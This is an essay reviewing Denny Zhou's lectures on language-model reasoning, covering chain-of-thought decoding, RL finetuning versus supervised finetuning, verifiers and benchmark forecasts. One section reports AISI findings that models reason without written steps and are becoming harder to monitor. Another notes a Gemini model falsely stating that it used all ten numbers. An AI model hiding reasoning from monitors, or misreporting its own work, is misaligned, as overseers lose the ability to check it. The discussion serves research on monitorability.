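This definition lets anyone settle the question by checking whether a model wrote something before its answer. It also fits the theorem, which depends on written tokens, not on any likeness to human thought. But it doesn't require the tokens to be correct, relevant or even meaningful. A row of dots would count, although dots didn't help LaMDA in the 2022 experiments. Li and colleagues explain that the dots failed because they carry no intermediate results to the next step.

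Some evidence suggests that models need little of the English in their written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models did almost as well on arithmetic and similar tasks when their chains kept only numbers and symbols. Replacing whole intermediate numbers with single special tokens that no person could read worked even better than the ordinary chain on multiplication of two five-digit numbers, though it did worse on problems with larger stored values. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that the tokens store the state of a computation between one pass through the network and the next, and that their meaning as English text is a poor guide to that role. Both papers fit well with the theorem, in which the written tokens are only 0s and 1s.

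It is harder to explain why wrong steps can help. Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which examples with incorrect reasoning still improved a model's accuracy, but the model might have copied only the format and written correct steps of its own. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that placed a written record of a search algorithm before each solution. When they replaced these records with ones unrelated to the maze, the models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better. Such tokens can't be storing the intermediate results that they appear to store. They may help by giving the network extra computation or in some other way, but the circuit theorem does not explain the benefit.

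*Position* (2025), whose full title includes "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens", objects to treating these tokens as a trace of thinking. Zhou partly agrees, and reminded his audience several times that language models are probabilistic models, not humans. Yet in his slides he also describes a "human-like reasoning process" that emerges from generating one token after another. His example is a Gemini model's written search for a way to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10. His definition does not support that description, which would require showing that the written search led the model to the answer.

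### Reasoning without visible text

Zhou's definition also excludes anything a model works out inside its layers, and models now work out a good deal there. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. One is models' need to write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had reached problems that would take about 6 minutes.

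This does not refute the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. The time a student needs is also a poor measure of how many steps must happen in sequence, because a network can try many things in parallel. The theorem limits something closer to "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes this measure.

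Greater depth does not seem to account for the recent gains. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested OpenAI models on sequential problems without a chain of thought. At a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra solved problems about seven times as long as GPT-4 did, though OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had put their depths within a factor of two of each other. Astra solved some of the long but simple tests with statistical tricks, so the factor of seven overstates its serial ability. Even so, earlier models probably used their depth quite badly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as models get better at predicting their pretraining text, and with some changes of architecture.

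Researchers have also built models without a fixed depth, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This adds serial computation without adding text. Zhou's definition would not count this computation as reasoning, even when the model solves a problem that an earlier one could solve only by writing out the steps. The definition described the models of 2022 well, but it now excludes much of what people want to call reasoning.

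### Chain-of-thought decoding

The theorem concerns what transformers could do with the right parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) studied what pretrained models already do. On a slide at Stanford, Zhou marked as "WRONG" the belief that these models cannot reason without a special prompt or further training. Many researchers had reached that conclusion because a pretrained model given a bare question usually answers at once and often gets it wrong. Zhou attributes this to greedy decoding, which shows only one of the texts that the model could produce.

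Chain-of-thought decoding looks at several of them:

1. Give the model the question with no examples and no instruction to think.
2. Take the ten most probable first tokens, not just the top one.
3. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten responses.
4. Find the final answer in each response and measure the model's confidence in it.
5. Keep the response with the highest confidence.

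Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{x_t\in\text{answer}}\left[p(x_t^1\mid x_{<t})-p(x_t^2\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

In this formula, *k* labels the response, and *x*ₜ¹ and *x*ₜ² are the most likely and second most likely tokens at position *t*. A value near 1 means that the most likely token at each position in the answer had almost all the probability, and a value near 0 means that the top two tokens were about equally likely.

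Wang and Zhou asked PaLM 2-L whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. These are six of its responses:

| Rank of first token | Response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 5 | He was born in an even year. | 0.0 |
| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

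The model could already produce the year, but its greedy answer did not use it. Only the two responses that state the year first have high confidence. The fifth response is also correct, but its confidence is zero, so it is no better than a guess.

A majority vote would often fail in this setting. In a GSM8K problem about the price of 16 glasses, several responses gave the wrong answer of 60 dollars, none with a confidence above 0.06, while one that worked through the discount reached the correct 64 with a confidence of 0.994. Ordinary sampling doesn't help much either, because the samples rarely begin with anything but a direct answer. Self-consistency without a prompt raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K only from 34.8% to 40.6%, while chain-of-thought decoding reached 63.2%.

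Both models made large gains in accuracy, shown in percent in the table below. MultiArith is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and the year questions are about 100 celebrities. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of how to respond to requests, many of which include written steps.

| Model | Task | Greedy decoding | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 34.8 | 63.2 |
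| PaLM 2-L | Even or odd year | 57.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Even or odd year | 35.0 | 66.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | MultiArith | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Even or odd year | 62.2 | 73.5 |

The instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L scored 67.8% on GSM8K, so changing only the decoding method closed most of the gap between the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one.

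Confidence is a good way to find the responses that contain reasoning steps. Wang and Zhou checked 100 GSM8K questions by hand, and in 88% of them the most confident response contained a chain of thought. Confidence less clearly indicates whether the steps are correct. Once a model has written that a calculation comes to 64, its final answer just repeats that number, so the model could be equally confident if the calculation were wrong.

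### What a prompt adds

According to Wang and Zhou, the model can already produce a good solution to familiar problems, and worked examples in the prompt only make that solution likely enough for greedy decoding to find. In 2022, the examples had seemed to teach the model how to reason. Wang and Zhou's account also explains why the instruction "Let's think step by step" works without any examples. Zhou recalled that he thought the paper proposing the phrase was a joke. He then tried it on PaLM and was shocked that it helped, because he knew PaLM's training had nothing to do with the trick.

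Zhou's claim in his slides that "all we need is decoding" goes too far even for familiar problems. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 75.1% with the step-by-step instruction and a single greedy response, compared with 63.2% from decoding with ten responses and no instruction. The smaller Mistral 7B scored higher with decoding (25.1%) than with the instruction (17.5%). Combining the instruction with a version of the decoding method that adds up the confidence for each answer gave the best results, 87.0% for PaLM 2-L and 48.4% for Mistral 7B.

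The method also weakens quickly on unfamiliar tasks. When PaLM 2-L had to track a coin through two possible flips, chain-of-thought decoding raised its accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with four flips accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, little better than chance. On the hardest arithmetic expressions in the study, accuracy rose from zero to 16%. The model often calculated from left to right and ignored the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were usually present when a problem took one or two steps but were hard to find when it took three or more. They write that worked examples play a "teaching" role on such artificial tasks, because the model mostly copies the method the examples demonstrate. The last-letter task that Zhou started from is probably one of these tasks.

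A further objection is that pretraining text is full of worked solutions, so a "pretrained" model has already been trained on many examples of written steps. The Columbia slides make this point about textbooks, which often show every step of a method on a particular problem. Wang and Zhou's own results support the objection, since correct chains were more common for the kinds of task prominent in pretraining data. Pretrained models can still reason in Zhou's sense without a special prompt, but they probably owe much of that ability to people who wrote their reasoning down. Rivest and Sloan's result suggests that these written steps matter so much because text that includes them is far easier to learn from than answers alone.

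Decoding ten responses for every question takes about ten times as much computation as decoding one. Wang and Zhou suggested finetuning the model on the reasoning chains they found so that it would write such chains by default.

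## 2025: Reinforcement learning, verifiers and the tasks left over

Chain-of-thought decoding finds good solutions that a model rarely ranks first. In his Stanford lecture on 29 April 2025, Zhou asked how to train a model to rank them first on its own. By then he had become critical of prompting, which he called "actually weird" in his slides because nobody shows a person similar solved problems before asking a question.

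### What Zhou held against human solutions

The obvious alternative is supervised finetuning. People write step-by-step solutions to a set of problems, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. For a question *x* and a human solution *y*\* with tokens *y*\*₁, *y*\*₂ and so on, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters. Zhou lists two drawbacks on his slides: "Does not generalize well" and "Scaling does not help much". In the lecture, Zhou traced this view to the summer of 2021, when his team found that the method worked poorly on reasoning, collected more data and still got poor results. He gave no figures. His diagnosis was that the fault lay with the human authors of the solutions. A member of his team had told him that solutions written by a model could be better training material, which surprised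 him at first.

### The RL finetuning loop

RL finetuning replaces the human solutions with the model's own:

1. Sample several solutions to each problem from the model.
2. Check each final answer with a verifier, such as a program that compares it with the known answer.
3. Raise the probability of the correct solutions and lower that of the wrong ones.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

STaR, an earlier method from 2022, trained a model on its own correct solutions, mainly to save the cost of human labels. Zhou said a member of his team had invented RL finetuning, though he believed several institutions had found the idea independently. The earliest academic paper he had noticed on the full loop was published by ByteDance researchers in January 2024.

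The loop maximises the expected score of the model's own outputs. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score of solution *y* to question *x*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The direction in which to change the parameters is itself an average, so sampling can estimate it:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

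With scores of 0 and 1, wrong solutions drop out of this formula, and each update amounts to supervised finetuning on the model's own correct solutions. To push wrong solutions down as well, algorithms compare each score with the average. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of solutions to the same question and weights solution *i* by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its score. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

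Zhou justifies the loop with what he calls the first principle of machine learning, "Directly optimize what we want!" Supervised finetuning trains the model to resemble human-written text, whereas the user wants a correct answer. An audience member suggested another reason, that the model learns more easily from its own solutions because they are closer to what it would write anyway, and Zhou agreed.

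The field moved in the same direction. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the year's major new stage of training.

### Testing the claim about generalization

Chu, Zhai and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model combines four cards into an expression equal to 24, and in a navigation task, it follows directions through city streets. They trained the model under one set of rules and tested it under another. For instance, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.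 The table shows percentages, which for text navigation are the share of individual steps the model got right.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | After supervised finetuning | After RL finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Colour of the cards (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
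| City (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The results support Zhou, but the model had already gone through some supervised finetuning before RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage in the card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer.

The collapse to 1.3% also looks more like a failure to follow new instructions than a failure to reason. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave finetuned models new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. On Sokoban, a Qwen model still scored 93%, so it had learned the game and was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. They fixed this by varying the instructions, for example by replacing "up" and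 "down" with random words and stating what each word meant.

Lin and colleagues also point out that the usual training examples contained only answers, so they added examples with written steps. These are the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban, in percent:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 |
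| Written steps | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Written steps, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL finetuning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Supervised finetuning performs better here, but it was trained on steps written by a model that had gone through RL finetuning, and the team discarded that model's wrong solutions. The reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak, since it solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles with a Llama model.

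Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, came closest to testing the claim about scale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. RL finetuning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised finetuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. The comparison was unequal, however, because RL had used eight sampled solutions per problem. With as many correct solutions, about 39,000, supervised finetuning nearly matched RL, and with 98,000 wrong solutions added, it did equally well. A mixture with 10% of the solutions from a larger model did better than RL finetuning.

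Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong solutions helped because many of them contain correct steps. Slides from Stanford CS224R, a course on reinforcement learning, report that Setlur and colleagues made training eight times as data-efficient as imitation alone by also training the model, step by step, to avoid the errors in incorrect solutions.

Formatting may also explain some of the gap between the methods. After supervised finetuning on the larger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the format the grading program expected.

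The Chinese company DeepSeek had already reported a prominent counterexample in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. Smaller models trained to imitate R1's solutions improved a great deal. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise notes that imitating a stronger model can improve a relatively small model's reasoning more than reinforcement learning does. Many of the comparisons also used small or early models, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out, so their results may not apply to the largest ones.

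Zhou's statement that scaling doesn't help is therefore too broad. Supervised finetuning can generalize well with enough varied solutions, at least when a model wrote them. But Zhou was criticizing training on step-by-step solutions written by people, which none of these experiments used. Hou and colleagues' results support the idea behind his complaint, because training on solutions from a version of the same model led to better generalization than training on those from the stronger model.

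### Does the verifier matter more than the algorithm?

Zhou wrote in his slides, "A reliable verifier is the most crucial in RL finetuning, not the RL algorithm." He told the audience that researchers had produced many variants of RL algorithms and invited anyone who had found one significantly better than the rest to tell him.

The first half is hard to dispute, since the score is the objective's only measure of correctness. A model that maximises a faulty score will learn whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Some evidence also suggests that more checking helps. In the card game, the verifier responded to each attempt and the model could try again. Chu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, accuracy under the new rules rose by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

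The second half goes too far if it means that the training method hardly matters. Hou and colleagues note that following the plain gradient often works badly because the estimates are too noisy, so researchers use GRPO and similar algorithms. The self-correction work at Google DeepMind also depended on a specially designed training method, in addition to an answer checker. Zhou's claim is more plausible as a comparison among established algorithms.

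### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If pretrained models can already reason, RL finetuning might only make their good solutions more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability *p* on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. Pass@256 measures what the model can produce at all, while pass@1 measures what a user would normally get.

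Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL finetuning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. The finetuned models were ahead with few attempts per question (small *k*), but the base models caught up with many (large *k*). As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two questions, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The model becomes much more useful, with average pass@1 rising from 2% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the questions, so average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

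This fits well with Zhou's view that prompting and finetuning reshape a distribution that already contains the reasoning. The loop also means that a model that never samples a correct solution to a question gets no reward from that question. Lin and colleagues had to begin with a little supervised finetuning because their base models seldom earned any reward.

There are two good reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning creates nothing. First, with hundreds of tries, a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck or through faulty steps, so a high pass@k does not guarantee that it could reason its way to the answer. Second, practice on easy problems can make hard ones solvable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, and even a set of 256 tries would include a correct solution only about 0.26%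 of the time. If training on other problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves this one 59% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step occasionally.

In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Work by Hou and colleagues suggests that surfacing what a model can already do is also valuable. They had a model label the methods in their training solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more new questions with them. How much reinforcement learning adds probably depends on how long it runs and on which problems, so the result of Yue and colleagues is not a fixed limit.

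### Learning and search

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the essay "The Bitter Lesson" that two methods, learning and search, keep improving with more computation. Zhou told his audience that learning is enough. His example was a puzzle he gave to Google's Gemini 2.0 in its thinking mode in December 2024. The model had to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. He picked 2025, the coming year, so that the puzzle would not be in the training data.

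The model reasoned that such a large target needs multiplication, noticed that 2025 is 45 × 45, which Zhou himself had missed, and looked for two parts near 45. Its answer on Zhou's slide is

$$(10\times4+5)\times(9\times3+8+7+2+1)=45\times45=2025$$

The arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong because it leaves out the 6. The model nevertheless states that it has used all ten numbers exactly once. A correct solution is close by:

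$$(10\times4+5)\times(6\times3+9+8+7+2+1)=2025$$

The slide still shows a model finding a promising approach without trying every combination. But it is a weak argument for doing without search, since a short program could have tried the combinations and rejected the model's answer. It also illustrates Zhou's point about verifiers, because a verifier that checked only the total would have rewarded the mistake.

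When a listener asked about search, Zhou qualified his claim. He said developers do not need to think about search while building a model, but the finished model can use search as a tool, for instance by writing a Python program. He compared this to other kinds of tool use and said his own research was about the model's fundamental abilities.

The card game is a fairer test because it is almost the same kind of puzzle. After finetuning on written steps with varied instructions, the Qwen model of Lin and colleagues solved 96% of games with four cards, the number it had trained on, but only 29% with five. The team generated the solutions in its training data with a program that tried the possibilities. A much larger model would do better than this one, which has about 7 billion parameters, but a learned method can become much less accurate as the number of combinations grows.

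Search is also harder to separate from learning than Zhou's slogan implies. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem to find one that was correct, which is a simple search with a verifier selecting the result. RL finetuning does something similar in every round. A reasoning model may also search within its text by trying an approach and abandoning it, although the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics* suggest that text can look like a search without functioning as one. Zhou has a stronger case for rejecting search procedures that people design by hand for each kind of problem.

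Zhou was happy to combine retrieval with reasoning. In his slides, he gives the example of finding the area of a square with corners at (−2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, −6) and (−6, −2). GPT-3.5 failed until the prompt included an instruction to recall a related problem first. It then recalled the formula for the distance between two points, found a side length of √32 and answered 32. Zhou described "deep research" products, which look up material before answering, as the same idea.

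### Tasks without a checkable answer

Zhou's main reservation about RL finetuning is that "Not all tasks are automatically verifiable". An audience member offered creative writing as an example, and Zhou added everyday programming. He thought coding would be very challenging for AI to solve, though he knew some people expected it to happen within a few years. Those people had competitive programming in mind, where tests can show whether a program works. In daily work, programmers also care about design, readability and how well others can work with the code. Zhou wanted researchers to spend less effort on new algorithms and more on such tasks, and on his closing slide he asked for real applications instead of more benchmark results.

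He was also less confident about the field than his 2023 slides suggest. When asked about AI's effect on jobs, he recalled telling a conference panel that he was most afraid of another AI winter (a period of declining interest and funding) and of losing his own job. He called the models good coding assistants but wasn't sure how much people needed their other uses.

Zhou's 2025 slides have no section on distraction, self-correction or premise order, the three failures he covered in his Berkeley lecture seven months earlier, and he did not explain the omission. *Why Intermediate Tokens Matter*, Data Thinking Notes' later summary of the 2025 lecture, attributes four points to him, all consistent with his slides. It also names Jonathan Lai at Google as the pioneer of RL finetuning, which Zhou had credited to a member of his team.

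### His forecasts in 2026

Zhou predicted that all benchmarks would soon be saturated, and he was right about mathematics. FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was among the hardest tests available when it appeared in July 2025. The best model then scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

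Programming has moved faster than Zhou expected. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. The job was very different from competitive programming, but a translation is unusually easy to check because the new program should behave like the old one. The original developers had also already made most of the design decisions. This example therefore counts against Zhou's forecast for large, well-specified jobs, but much less for the questions of design and readability he raised.

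Models have made less progress on open-ended judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with expert opinion as the standard. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, about nine pairs more than guessing would give, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, the newest models were no closer to saturating the benchmark. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.
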